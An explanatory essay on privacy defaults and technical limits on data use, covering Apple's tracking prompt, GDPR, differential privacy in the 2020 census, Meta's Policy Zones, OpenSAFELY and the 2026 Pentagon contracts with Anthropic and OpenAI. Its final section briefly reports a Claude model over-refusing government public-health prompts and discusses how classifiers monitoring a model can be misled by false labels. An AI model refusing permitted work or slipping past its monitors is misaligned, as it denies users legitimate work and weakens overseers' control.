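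The prompt also depends on Apple's definition of tracking. An app tracks someone if it links their data with data from other companies for advertising, or passes it to a data broker. Under this definition, Apple is not tracking people when it uses their App Store activity to choose adverts there, because the data never leaves the company. Apple asks about those adverts in a separate prompt with different wording.

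Competition authorities objected to how Apple had used this power. In March 2025 France's authority fined Apple €150 million. It did not object to the aim of protecting privacy, but Apple's prompt did not meet European consent law, so developers had to show a second one. Users therefore had to agree to tracking twice, though they could refuse it once. The authority also found that until late 2021 Apple had not asked for consent to its own personalised adverts. Italy's authority fined Apple €98.6 million in December 2025, also over the double request.

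Apple replied that the French authority had not required any specific changes to the prompt. It said it would appeal against the Italian decision, which it said favoured advertising companies and data brokers over privacy. It also insisted that its rules apply equally to all developers, including itself. The wording does apply equally, but a definition based on "other companies" favours a company that already holds plenty of data, as California's opt-out from sharing does. Apple could meet the French and Italian objections without weakening the default by letting developers ask for everything the law requires in a single prompt.

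### Europe's default and the cookie banner

Article 25 of the EU's GDPR requires controllers to process, by default, only the personal data necessary for each specific purpose. This covers how much data they collect, how long they keep it and who can see it. In 2023, Ireland's regulator fined TikTok €345 million, partly because the app had made children's accounts public by default.

A regulator can easily check whether an account is public by default, but deciding what data is "necessary for each specific purpose" is harder. If the map provider describes its purpose as "maps and relevant local offers", it can argue that the default should include the data needed for the offers. Tamò-Larrieux, Mayer and Zihlmann, in *Not Hardcoding but Softcoding Data Protection*, note that Article 25 covers every principle in the GDPR and can therefore seem a "hollow norm". The article also requires companies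 to build data protection into their products, but lets them take cost into account.

The default for cookies is stricter. The EU's ePrivacy Directive requires consent before a website stores or reads information on someone's device, except where the service needs it, so a user who doesn't respond has not consented. Websites responded with banners, and many ask again after a refusal. If someone has a 5% chance of clicking "accept" each time a website asks, through tiredness or by mistake, the chance that they accept at least once in n requests is 1 − 0.95ⁿ.

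| Minimum wait before asking again | Requests in a year | Chance of at least one "accept" |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52 | 93% |
| Three months | 4 | 19% |
| Four months | 3 | 14% |
| Six months | 2 | 10% |

Real people are more consistent than this, and some websites remember a refusal, so 93% is probably too high. Still, a limit on repeated requests may protect the default better than a stricter definition of consent would.

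The Commission's Digital Omnibus proposed that websites offer one-click refusal and wait six months after a refusal before asking again (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining Digital Omnibus*). A separate provision, Article 88b, would have required websites, except those of media companies, to obey choices that people made once in their browser. Zimmeck and colleagues explain that Global Privacy Control (GPC) alone could not have met this requirement, because it can signal a refusal or an objection but not consent, which Article 88b also covered. They add that the law would need to settle which choice prevails when someone sends a refusal through the browser and then clicks "accept" on a banner, because the GDPR does not rank one above the other.

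National governments have rejected the browser signal. The position they adopted in October 2026 would keep the ePrivacy rules and stop websites from asking for consent again for four months after a user accepts or refuses, according to *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*. Germany wanted three months, and Germany and France had opposed the Commission's plan because they feared it would harm European business. The governments would also allow more uses without consent, such as measuring a website's audience. That would remove some banners but would not make it easier to refuse the cookies that still need consent.

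### Who sets the default

A default setting limits data use more effectively than a legal definition when a company can't easily get around a user's refusal. Apple's block on the advertising identifier worked because the phone itself withheld the identifier when a user refused tracking. Do Not Track relied on websites to honor the refusal, and they had strong reasons not to. Global Privacy Control (GPC) falls between the two, since a website can ignore the signal but risks a fine if it does.

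Definitions still determine what the default covers. Apple had to define "tracking", and California had to define "sell" and "share" before Global Privacy Control (GPC) could have legal effect. A default of no permission reduces how many people a loophole in those definitions can affect, because a company can exploit a broad permission only against people who have given it.

Companies that make phones and browsers set most of the defaults, and some of them also sell advertising. Google makes Chrome and earns most of its revenue from adverts, so it has little reason to turn on the Global Privacy Control signal for everyone. Apple has a smaller advertising business, and its tracking prompt hurts some of its competitors. A legislature could set the default instead, but even California left the signal off. Colorado's rules bar a preinstalled browser from turning on such a signal by default, but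 accept one from a tool that people have chosen for its privacy.

Companies can also withdraw a default that no law requires. In October 2025 Apple warned that pressure from regulators might force it to remove its tracking prompt in Europe. Without the prompt, European law would still require apps to get consent, but the phone would no longer withhold the advertising identifier from apps that didn't ask.

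## Systems built so that forbidden uses are impossible or visible

Apple's block on the advertising identifier works because the app never gets the data. But a hospital or a map provider often needs the data for one purpose, and the difficulty is stopping its own staff from using it for another. For this situation too, engineers have built design constraints that make a forbidden use impossible or at least visible, whatever the rule's text permits.

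### Labels that follow the data

Ordinary access controls determine who may open a file but do little to control what happens to the data afterwards. For example, an employee allowed to read customers' journeys for route planning can copy them into a file that the advertising team may read. Information-flow control attaches a label to the data and copies that label to everything derived from it.

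Sen, Guha and colleagues, in *Bootstrapping Privacy Compliance in Big Data Systems*, describe such a system, which Microsoft had been running for over a year by 2014 on the data behind its search engine, Bing. Privacy staff write the rules in a language called Legalease, and a program called Grok maps where the data goes. Legalease rules have exceptions nested inside them, as statutes do. The map provider might write:

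```
DENY DataType Location UseForPurpose Advertising
  EXCEPT ALLOW DataType Location:CityOnly
```

The first line forbids advertising based on location, and the second allows it if the provider has reduced the location to a city. An exception changes only the clause that contains it. Twelve Microsoft employees, mostly privacy specialists with little coding experience, spent an average of 2.4 minutes on a one-page tutorial and then translated nine policy clauses. They scored an average of 4.65 out of 5 for correctness.

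Grok and the policy checker then work through the company's programs.

1. Grok reads the system's logs to find out which jobs read or wrote which files, and who ran them.
2. It guesses each job's purpose from the team of the person who ran it.
3. It guesses what each column of data contains from the column's name. "ClientIP", for example, probably holds internet addresses.
4. It copies the labels from each file to the jobs that read it, and on to the files that those jobs write. If a job uses a function called "Encrypt", the label on the output changes to "encrypted".
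5. The checker compares all of this with the policy and gives human auditors a list of suspected violations, with the most certain ones first.

The system therefore flags a forbidden flow but does not block it. It processed over 77,000 jobs a day, far more than human auditors could have reviewed, but it relied heavily on guesswork. Grok initially mislabeled a column called "emailResponseRate" as email addresses, and the team wrote about 2,500 corrections by hand to prevent such mistakes. After 12 developer teams had checked the most influential labels, about 60% of the data was labeled accurately. Sen and colleagues could not measure how many violations the system missed, and they acknowledge that it offers only weak guarantees against a developer who deliberately mislabels data.

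Meta has built a system, Policy Zones, that can also block flows. It had good reason to, because its advertising engineers had warned in a 2021 internal document, leaked in 2022, that they could not confidently promise to keep particular data away from a particular purpose. Meta (2024) explains the system with an invented rule that banana data may go into smoothies and fruit baskets but not banana bread. Engineers label the banana database, and the system reports every place the data flows to that lacks a matching label. For each one, the engineers either add the label or cut off the flow. After handling every report, they switch the system from logging to enforcement, and it blocks any new flow to an unlabelled destination.

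Meta's data warehouse checks a query before running it. According to Meta (2025), one program works out which datasets the query will read and write, and another compares the query's declared purpose with the purposes that each label allows. Suppose the map provider used such a system, with a "journeys" label that allowed only directions and security.

| Job | Declared purpose | Label on the output | Result |
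|---|---|---|---|
| Plans routes | Directions | Journeys | Runs |
| Picks adverts | Advertising | Journeys | Blocked |
| Plans routes | Directions | None | Blocked until an engineer adds the label or shows that it isn't needed |
| Picks adverts | Directions | Journeys | Runs |

The job in the last row runs because somebody lied about its purpose. A false purpose defeats this software just as a false entry in a hospital's log defeats an auditing program. Someone at the company also has to write the list of allowed purposes, which means deciding whether "security" includes scoring customers for fraud risk. In the talk *Policy Zones*, Waye (2025), an engineer at Meta, named translating privacy restrictions into code as one of the project's challenges.

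Labels can also spread too far. If every dataset derived from a message kept the message's label, even a worldwide count of messages would carry it. Meta therefore lets engineers remove labels under set rules, which can include a review by human experts. When training AI models, engineers can also override the labels that the system infers. They need these powers to do ordinary work, but each one lets a company argue that a restriction no longer applies. Marsala (2025) writes in *Purpose Limitation with Policy Zones* that Meta also had trouble with a single policy for all its privacy requirements, one of three early approaches it had to redesign.

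By October 2025, Meta had extended the system to data from its AI glasses. According to Meta (2025), a training job that uses this protected data starts only if the labels on all its training data permit the purpose. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier want the law to require something close to this, although Meta chooses the purposes itself. Outsiders cannot inspect the labels, so they have to rely on Meta's account for much of this.

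### What epsilon promises

One transformation that can justify removing a label at Meta is differential privacy. It limits how much any one person's record can affect what an organisation publishes. Let D and D′ be two datasets that differ only in one person's record, and let M be a method of publishing statistics that includes some randomness. The method is differentially private if, for every set S of possible results,

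Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

Here a smaller ε (epsilon) means stronger protection, and δ (delta) is a tiny extra allowance. If both were zero, each result would be equally likely whatever the person's record contained, so the results would contain no information about anybody.

Suppose a statistical agency wants to publish the number of people over 80 on a street. It can add a random number x to the count, drawn with probability proportional to e^(−ε|x|). One person's record changes the true count by at most 1, so adding or removing that record changes the probability of any published figure by a factor of at most e^ε, and δ can be zero. With ε = 1, the noise is within 3 of zero about 95% of the time. With ε = 0.1, it is within 30 of zero equally often, which would make the figure useless for one street but hardly matter for a city.

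The guarantee holds no matter what other information an attacker has. Removing a fixed list of identifiers can't guarantee that. But the mathematics doesn't determine what ε should be, and the guarantee doesn't prevent people from drawing conclusions from general patterns. If a census shows that nearly everyone in a village belongs to one religion, a stranger can guess a villager's religion whether or not that villager filled in the form.

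### The census of 2020

The US Census Act contains a short permitted-use rule. Officials may use people's answers only for statistical purposes, and they may not publish anything that lets readers identify the data a particular person or business supplied. Dwork (2026), one of the inventors of differential privacy, points out in *An American privacy emergency* that breaking the publication rule is a crime.

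From 1990 to 2010, the Census Bureau protected its tables mainly by swapping details between records. Its researchers later attacked the 2010 tables and reconstructed a record for every resident. About 46% of the records had exactly the right block, age, sex, race and ethnicity. Using commercial data, the researchers could correctly name about 17% of the population. The historian Steven Ruggles and other critics replied that random guesses would also match many real people, but the Bureau still considered the risk too high. According to Desfontaines's *Banning noise will be a disaster for statistical data products*, the Bureau chose differential privacy because this method kept the statistics more useful than the others that stopped the attack.

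In 2021 the Bureau released trial versions with different values of ε, then chose a higher one for the final data that states use to draw electoral districts. The table shows what each value guarantees against an attacker who initially believes there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that a resident gave a certain answer. That chance is equivalent to odds of 1 to 999, which publication can multiply by at most e^ε.

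| ε for data on people | Where it applies | Largest ratio, e^ε | Highest chance the attacker could reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A common textbook value | 2.7 | 0.27% |
| 4 | Trial version | 55 | 5.2% |
| 10.3 | Trial version | 30,000 | 97% |
| 17.14 | Final redistricting data | 28 million | 99.996% |

These figures leave out δ, which the Bureau set at one in ten billion, and a smaller separate ε for data on housing.

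A limit of 28 million guarantees almost nothing in the worst case, so the formal guarantee alone doesn't prove that the 2020 data is safe. But to get near that limit, an attacker would have to know nearly everyone else's answers, and the random noise would have to fall in an extremely unlikely pattern. The Bureau also tracked its privacy loss with a second measure, which limits the average logarithm of the ratio to 2.56. That is a factor of about 13, which would raise the attacker's estimate from 1 in 1,000 to about 1.3%. Desfontaines says that the Bureau chose its settings to get the most useful data at an acceptable level of privacy, not to provide a very strong guarantee.

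Many data users still thought the statistics had become too inaccurate. The Georgetown Center for Children and Families' *"Data Privacy" Concerns Could Mean Less Race and Ethnicity Data* (2026) explains that the Bureau added no noise to the state totals that determine seats in Congress. The Bureau did add noise to the redistricting data, where some blocks appeared to have only children living in them. Errors like these mostly cancel out when people add many blocks together, but they matter to a small town or a small minority group. Swapping had also caused errors, but users couldn't tell how large they were because the Bureau kept the swapping rate secret. Differential privacy let the Bureau publish its method and settings, which probably contributed to users' anger.

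Opponents had little success in court. Alabama sued in 2021 and failed to stop the Bureau. Columbia Gorge News reports that a court dismissed a later case in Florida in early 2026, and that the plaintiffs dropped their challenge to differential privacy when they refiled.

### A ban on noise

The Department of Commerce's *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026), an order of 4 June, then ended the practice by forbidding "noise infusion" in all statistics from the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA). The agencies must prefer coarsening, such as rounding numbers or grouping ages into ranges, and may suppress figures only as a last resort.

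Even this order has a problem with definitions. It describes noise infusion as modifying a dataset "by adding random values, or noise, to certain entries". Swapping moves existing values between records, so a literal reader might conclude that the Bureau could return to swapping. The Census Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026) rules this out by listing both swapping and synthetic data as noise infusion. However, the ban doesn't cover a working paper by the Bureau's own employees if it carries a disclaimer that the views are theirs.

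The Bureau says the order responds to concerns that noise made statistics less accurate and less trustworthy. The BEA had been about to adopt noise, but BEA now says that aggregation and rounding let it publish more data. The order's critics reply that coarsening can fail to protect anyone. Dwork describes a county with two towns, North Bend and South Bend, that each have one brewery and one bottling company. Suppose an agency never publishes a figure for a single business, only these totals:

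| Published total | Employees |
|---|---|
| Both businesses in North Bend | 42 |
| Both businesses in South Bend | 28 |
| Both breweries | 50 |
| Both bottling companies | 20 |
| North Bend's brewery and South Bend's bottling company, the two publicly owned businesses | 38 |

The totals for the breweries and the publicly owned businesses add up to 88, which counts North Bend's brewery twice and both South Bend businesses once. Subtracting South Bend's 28 leaves 60, so North Bend's brewery has 30 employees. The other three figures follow by subtraction. Each total complies with the order, but together they reveal each business's number of employees, which the Census Act protects.

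The order doesn't override the Act, so the agency would have to withhold at least one total. The Act specifies a result and the order specifies methods, and the agencies may have to publish less to satisfy both. *A Trump push to cut 'statistical noise' could mean less data* (Wang, 2026) reports that this could affect the data for redistricting. *Commerce’s Data Privacy Directive Could Weaken Tax Policy Analysis* (Johnson and Bowen) says the order moves the agencies back towards the standards of the 1980 census.

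Dwork also sees a political motive. The Center for Renewing America, a group founded by the president's budget director, had complained that even with a citizenship question on the census, "it will be impossible to ascertain the status of individuals" while the Bureau used differential privacy. Dwork observes that the Act requires the Bureau to hide that kind of information about individuals.

The order does not affect statistics the Bureau has already published. The Bureau plans to release trial data for the 2030 census in mid-2027 and to move its largest household survey, the American Community Survey, fully to the new methods by 2029. APDU, a group of data users, says in *Explaining Department Administrative Order “Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products” (DAO 216-26)* (2026) that the order has delayed that survey indefinitely.

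### Sending the code to the records

Researchers often need more detail than published tables can safely provide. In 2020, a team led by the University of Oxford and the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine set up OpenSAFELY, which lets researchers study the records of nearly everyone registered with a family doctor in England without receiving a copy.

1. A researcher applies to the health service, NHS England, for approval of a specific project.
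2. The researcher writes an analysis program and tests it on made-up records with the same structure as the real ones.
3. The program runs on secure computers at the companies that already store the doctors' records.
4. Trained staff check the resulting tables for figures that might identify someone, and release only the ones that pass.
5. A public website lists every run. Researchers may keep their code private at first but later have to publish it.

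This protects patients from a researcher who wants to look up a neighbour or take the records to a new job. It also makes a change of purpose visible. If a project approved to study vaccines ran a program that ranked patients by their likely cost to an insurer, other people could read the code and object. But they might object too late, because publication can come months after the run.

The software doesn't determine which projects deserve approval. OpenSAFELY's legal basis at first covered only research on COVID-19, and in 2025 the government widened it to other subjects. The same design served both purposes, so the limit on research subjects came entirely from the law. Staff who check the tables also face the brewery problem, since two tables that are harmless separately can together reveal someone's details. Hiding small counts and rounding the rest reduces this risk, but a method without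 calculated noise gives no mathematical limit on what a long series of tables reveals.

### Who controls the constraint

All these systems move some decisions from lawmakers and judges to the people who configure software. When the Census Bureau raised ε from 10.3 to 17.14, it decided how much privacy to give up for more accurate maps. A committee of senior officials made that choice after hearing from data users, without a vote in Congress. The Data Foundation, a research group that promotes the use of government data, warns that technical work can conceal policy choices and wants the two clearly separated. It adds that a policy can also require more than any method can achieve. The Commerce Department was entitled to give accuracy more weight than the Bureau had, but it banned a technique instead of saying how much risk it would accept. The Bureau was left to find out whether the remaining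 techniques could satisfy the law.

Constraints can also block uses that the law allows, such as the search for a missing hiker. Biega and Finck point out that a company that removes sensitive details from its data may be unable to check whether its service treats some groups unfairly. Hospitals often deal with such cases by letting a human override the system. In an emergency, a doctor can open a restricted record by giving a reason, and someone can review the decision later.

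But an override can become routine. In 2006 Lillian Røstad and Ole Edsberg studied the access logs of a Norwegian hospital system and found that staff used the override far too often for it to count as an exception. The log was so large, and the reasons in it so uninformative, that nobody could realistically check it for misuse. An override probably works best where emergencies are rare enough for someone to review every one. The map provider could easily review 20 rescue requests a month, but not 20,000.

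Whoever runs a constraint can also change it. Meta can add a purpose to its list, and the Commerce Department needed only a two-page order to end a method that the Census Bureau had spent years developing. One answer is to divide control. An OpenSAFELY researcher who wanted to misuse records would have to get past NHS England, the staff who check the tables and anyone who reads the public log. A law can also require a company to keep a constraint in place, or a supplier can keep control of the constraint after selling the system. OpenAI relied on this last idea in its 2026 contract with the Pentagon.

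The objection about contesting results is harder to answer. If the map provider's software wrongly refuses a request, an employee can't argue with it as a lawyer could with a judge. Tamò-Larrieux and colleagues point out that European data protection law rarely gives a plain yes or no, because it has to balance people's rights against other interests. They therefore oppose "hardcoding", which embeds legal decisions in program code. They prefer "softcoding", which keeps thresholds and conditions separate from the code so that users can inspect and change them. This makes it possible for judges to control the system, and even for people to disobey it.

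Softcoding could also make loopholes easier to create. If any manager at the map provider could edit the list of permitted purposes, one of them could add "relevant local offers" in seconds. The provider could let everyone read the list but require a regulator's approval for additions. If a court later ruled that scoring customers for fraud was not "security", an engineer could delete one entry, and the system would block every job that declared fraud scoring as its purpose.

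## A contract tested in 2026: the Pentagon, Anthropic and OpenAI on domestic surveillance

A supplier that keeps running its own safeguards after a sale can block a use that the customer's lawyers think the contract allows. The US Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, faced this issue in practice in early 2026. Two AI companies wanted to stop the military from using their models for mass surveillance of Americans. Anthropic relied on a written ban, while OpenAI accepted looser wording and said its technical safeguards would provide much of the protection.

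### From a memo to a ban

In a memo on 9 January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" terms into every contract for AI services within 180 days. *Military AI Policy by Contract* (Tillipman, 2026) points out that Hegseth also told them to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". That second instruction could cover a company's software as well as its contracts.

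Defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. According to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), the military's version of Anthropic's usage policy already allowed offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis, but not mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. When the Pentagon demanded in autumn 2025 that Anthropic remove every restriction, the company gave up most of them and kept those two.

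Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing either. It couldn't see how the military used Claude. The military's version scored prompts for risk, but Anthropic had no access to the scores, and the software couldn't block anything.

On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on the 27th to accept "all lawful uses". Otherwise he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might spy on or sabotage the government, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. Anthropic refused publicly on the 26th. The next day, about an hour before the deadline, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced the designation. OpenAI signed its own agreement the same day.

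### The clause of 28 February

OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) quotes parts of the contract. The department may use the system "for all lawful purposes". Any handling of private information for intelligence work must comply with the Fourth Amendment, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act and several other authorities. The contract also forbids "unconstrained monitoring of U.S. persons' private information as consistent with these authorities".

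The word "unconstrained" weakens the ban, because nearly every official programme has some constraint, such as a written purpose or a limit on who may run searches. An agency with either one could monitor a million Americans and argue that the monitoring was constrained. The end of the sentence is also ambiguous, since it could mean that the ban covers only what the listed laws already prohibit and so adds nothing to them.

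Critics focused on the phrase "private information". Axios' *OpenAI-Pentagon deal faces same safety concerns that plagued Anthropic talks* noted that the phrase excluded publicly available information, including the location, browsing and financial records that data brokers sell. Anthropic had asked for an explicit ban on collecting such data about Americans in bulk, and the Pentagon had refused. Agencies can generally buy this data legally. In Nolan's (2026) *OpenAI’s Pentagon deal raises new questions about AI and mass surveillance*, Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy & Technology said that letting AI analyse massive amounts of it could in effect become mass surveillance.

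OpenAI's head of national security partnerships, Katrina Mulligan, told a questioner on X that the Pentagon had no legal authority to analyse commercial data at scale. The Intercept's *OpenAI on Surveillance and Autonomous Killings* called this false and cited the declassified 2022 report in which government advisers described purchases of such data. If Mulligan's answer reflected how OpenAI understood the clause, OpenAI and the Pentagon signed the contract with different ideas of what the clause allowed.

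### What the amendment changed

After the criticism, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked the Pentagon to rework the contract. The text OpenAI announced on 2 March says that, "consistent with applicable laws", the system must not be "intentionally used for domestic surveillance" of Americans. A second sentence says that the department understands this to prohibit "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring", "including through the procurement or use of commercially acquired personal or identifiable information".

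| Words | Use they might let through | Effect of the amendment |
|---|---|---|
| "unconstrained" | Monitoring many Americans under some written procedure | The new ban does not contain this word |
| "private information" | Analysing location data bought from brokers | The new text names commercially acquired data |
| "intentionally", "deliberate" | Compiling information on Americans during a search aimed at foreigners | The amendment introduced these words |
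| "consistent with applicable laws" | Anything the Pentagon's lawyers consider lawful | A similar phrase now opens the ban |
| "surveillance" | Building dossiers on citizens from existing databases | The new text uses the word but OpenAI has published no definition |

The second row is a real improvement. An official can no longer argue that bought data falls outside the ban because it isn't private. The new text also omits the word "mass", so it covers deliberately tracking a single American. But if a broker sold the movements of phones without their owners' names, the Pentagon could dispute whether the data was "personal or identifiable". That argument ought to fail, because a few places and times are enough to single somebody out.

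The word "intentionally" creates a new gap. Suppose an analyst is looking for a foreign spy and asks the model to trace every phone that came near a certain consulate last month. If 5,000 of those phones belong to Americans, the model compiles their movements too, even though the analyst intended only to find one foreigner. Tillipman warns that compliance could depend on how officials describe a task, regardless of its effect, and that the qualifier "may swallow the prohibition". She suggests either a definition of surveillance that includes foreseeable by-products, or procedures that treat those by-products as regulated events. A contract could, for example, require analysts to log and delete the records of those 5,000 phones.

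The opening phrase, "consistent with applicable laws", has a more innocent explanation than critics allow. A court can authorise surveillance of an American working for a foreign power, and the Pentagon may not have wanted the contract to rule out helping with such a case. But if the phrase exempts everything lawful, the sentence about commercial data has almost no effect, because buying that data is generally lawful. Courts usually avoid readings that leave part of a text without effect, so a judge would have good reason to reject that broad reading.

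Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the Army, doubted that the Pentagon would regard building dossiers on citizens as "surveillance". Carson co-founded a political group that Anthropic partly funds, but his objection doesn't depend on who makes it. "Tracking" and "monitoring" suggest ongoing activity, whereas a model can assemble a profile from old records in a few seconds.

OpenAI also said the department had affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would not use the service without a new agreement. On its face, this excludes the Defense Intelligence Agency, which has bought Americans' phone location data. However, OpenAI has not published any contract wording for this commitment, and Carson did not believe the contract contained it. When Axios' *Scoop* reported the amendment, the parties had agreed on its wording but had not formally signed it.

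### Who decides what is lawful

The Pentagon argued that the law already protects Americans and that a contractor should not add to it. Emil Michael, its lead negotiator, said the department "does not engage in any unlawful domestic surveillance". Hegseth told Anthropic that other suppliers had never raised such concerns and would never have a veto. One democratic argument for this position is that voters can remove a president but not a software company's chief executive. Even Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a critic of military AI, told The Intercept that it was worrying for private corporations to make decisions that belong to states (*The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, 2026).

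Anthropic agreed that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier. But the company argued that Congress wrote the existing law before AI could combine scattered records into a picture of someone's life, so a standard of "all lawful uses" allows uses that the law does not yet address. This seems right about bought data, where the legal gap is well documented, but it still leaves open whether a company should fill the gap while Congress does nothing.

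OpenAI tried to reduce its dependence on the government's view of the law. It says the contract refers to surveillance and weapons laws "as they exist today", so a later change would not loosen the limits. Jain saw nothing in the published text to prevent policies from changing. The extracts give some support to both readings. They cite the directive on autonomous weapons with its date, 25 January 2023, which suggests a fixed version, but the surveillance clause refers only to "applicable DoD directives", with no date. Freezing current law would not restrict purchases of data, because current law allows them.

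Tillipman thinks the main difference between the companies was who had the authority to interpret the limits. Anthropic wanted explicit bans that it could enforce as the supplier. OpenAI's contract defines similar limits by pointing to laws and policies that the Pentagon interprets and applies. If OpenAI disagrees with an interpretation, it can pursue a dispute that may take months or years, by which time the surveillance has happened. If the agreement is an "other transaction", a flexible deal outside the usual rules for federal contracts, even the dispute procedure depends on what the parties negotiated.

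OpenAI says it could terminate the contract if the government broke it. Terminating the contract would not undo the breach, and might not be possible during a war. Tillipman cites a Washington Post report that the administration would have used government powers to keep Claude running if Anthropic had tried to withdraw it before a replacement was ready.

### Safeguards that OpenAI runs itself

Tillipman thinks OpenAI's technical safeguards may be the deal's most meaningful protection, because they could stop a forbidden use before it happens. The models run only in the cloud, where OpenAI operates the safety software, not on devices in the field. OpenAI also runs classifiers, which Built In's *Is OpenAI’s Pentagon Deal as Safe as it Sounds?* describes as small models that monitor a larger one and can block some of its actions. Finally, OpenAI staff with security clearances work with the department.

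Cloud-only deployment limits weapons more than surveillance. A drone can't rely on a model in a distant data centre because it may lose its connection, but an analyst with a database of phone records can. OpenAI seems to recognise this, since it lists cloud deployment as a reason for confidence about autonomous weapons but not about surveillance. Cloud deployment still helps limit surveillance indirectly, by letting OpenAI run and update the classifiers.

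A classifier also needs a definition of surveillance. If an analyst uploads a table of locations for phones identified by codes and asks which phones regularly visit the same building, the request may not show whether the owners are Americans, whether a broker sold the data or whether a court approved the search. The classifier's output would then be a guess or depend on a label supplied by the analyst, which could be false.

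A classifier's errors also matter when forbidden requests are rare, because most of the requests it blocks may be lawful. Suppose the Defense Department, which has more than two million service members and nearly 800,000 civilian employees, makes a million requests a day, of which 100 are forbidden. A classifier that catches 95% of the forbidden requests and wrongly flags 0.1% of the lawful ones would block 95 forbidden requests and about 1,000 lawful ones, so roughly 11 of every 12 blocks would be mistakes. Enough cleared staff could review these 1,095 or so requests each day, but only if the department let them see the details.

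Some evidence about the safeguards comes from contract documents that The Intercept obtained through a lawsuit. Its *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) reports that OpenAI's 27 February agreement has a section called "System Oversight", which the government blacked out completely. The released documents on Google's and xAI's agreements contain no such section. OpenAI's agreement also provides for its engineers to help military staff install and use the system, including at combat commands. Engineers whose job is to make the system useful may not be the best people to stop its use, though OpenAI says safety researchers are also involved.

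### If a safeguard blocks a lawful use

Tillipman asks which provision controls if OpenAI's safeguards block a request that "all lawful purposes" would permit. The answer isn't in the published extracts, but it might be in the blacked-out section.

In practice the safeguard would prevail at first, because a request blocked by the classifier stays blocked until somebody changes the software. The Pentagon then has to complain, and OpenAI can make it explain what the request was for. When Anthropic had only a written usage policy, the Pentagon could act first, and Anthropic would have had to complain afterwards, if it found out.

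The Pentagon has several ways to respond. Hegseth's memo already discourages the use of models with such constraints. An earlier version of OpenAI's contract, which The Intercept obtained, called for models with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI says this was a draft and that it rejected the phrase. A government lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed contract, then later said it was not the final version. The government blacked out all the text under the same heading in the February agreement, so outsiders can't check whether the phrase is still there. Either way, the earlier version is good evidence that the Pentagon wanted models that rarely refuse.

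In June, a presidential memorandum strengthened the government's position. *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, by Nguyen and Horowitz, explains that the memorandum requires that no company be able to disable, degrade or materially modify an AI system in military use without the government's knowledge and approval. If that rule applies to OpenAI's deployment, the company might need permission to tighten a classifier, although OpenAI said in February that it kept full discretion over its safety software. The memorandum also rejects unlawful domestic surveillance, but Nguyen observes that it leaves open who decides what is unlawful.

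The Pentagon can also take a blocked request to another supplier. In May it announced agreements with Nvidia, Google, SpaceX and others for its classified networks (Setty, 2026, *Pentagon Reaches AI Deals For Classified Network Use*). Altman told employees that one competitor would probably offer to do whatever the government wanted. He hoped OpenAI's models would be good enough for the government to tolerate safeguards that annoyed it. Whether the safeguards survive therefore depends partly on how far OpenAI stays ahead of its competitors.

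### Two courts and two designations

Hegseth designated Anthropic under two separate statutes, and Anthropic challenged each in a different court. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California struck down one designation. She also blocked Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order that military contractors stop doing any business with the company.

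Lin found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its public criticism, and that it had acted without giving the company a proper chance to respond. She also held that Anthropic did not meet the statute's definition of a supply-chain risk. The government's whole justification was a four-page memo, written after two of the three actions it defended. The memo relied on the claim that Anthropic had backdoor access to Claude once the military had installed it, but by August nobody disputed that it had none. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, which left only its claim that it could not trust Anthropic.

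The ruling did not require the Pentagon to buy from Anthropic or accept its limits, since both sides agreed that the department could choose its suppliers. It also did not decide whether AI analysis of bought data is lawful or what OpenAI's clause means. Thayer (2026) objected in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty that arises when an essential supplier "reserves control over lawful military uses". That uncertainty is a good reason to choose another supplier, but a weaker reason to stop a military contractor from using Claude for unrelated work.

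A month later, on 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation, two to one. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) says the majority rejected the claim of retaliation and thought the Pentagon had acted reasonably. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during an operation.

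This worry has some basis, because training can make a model refuse requests without anyone at the company intervening. In 2025 a commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the government's public health agency until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem. But Anthropic's ban on surveillance was only a contract term, which could not shut anything down. The worry applies more directly to OpenAI's classifiers, which the Pentagon accepted.

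In dissent, Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson read the statute as covering suppliers that might sabotage a product or extract data from it. She said the statute's history concerned hostile states, not a contractor openly enforcing its own terms (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*). The government's power to punish a supplier over a permitted-use clause thus depended on another disputed definition.

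On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, with support from 17 former officials from both parties (Vincent, 2026, DefenseScoop). The case was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. By September the Pentagon had moved about 90% of its classified AI work away from Anthropic, so a victory might not bring much of that business back.

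No court has yet interpreted OpenAI's surveillance clause, and perhaps none ever will. Only OpenAI and the government are parties to the agreement, so an American whose movements were traced with a model probably couldn't sue to enforce it. That person would also be unlikely to learn of the tracing.
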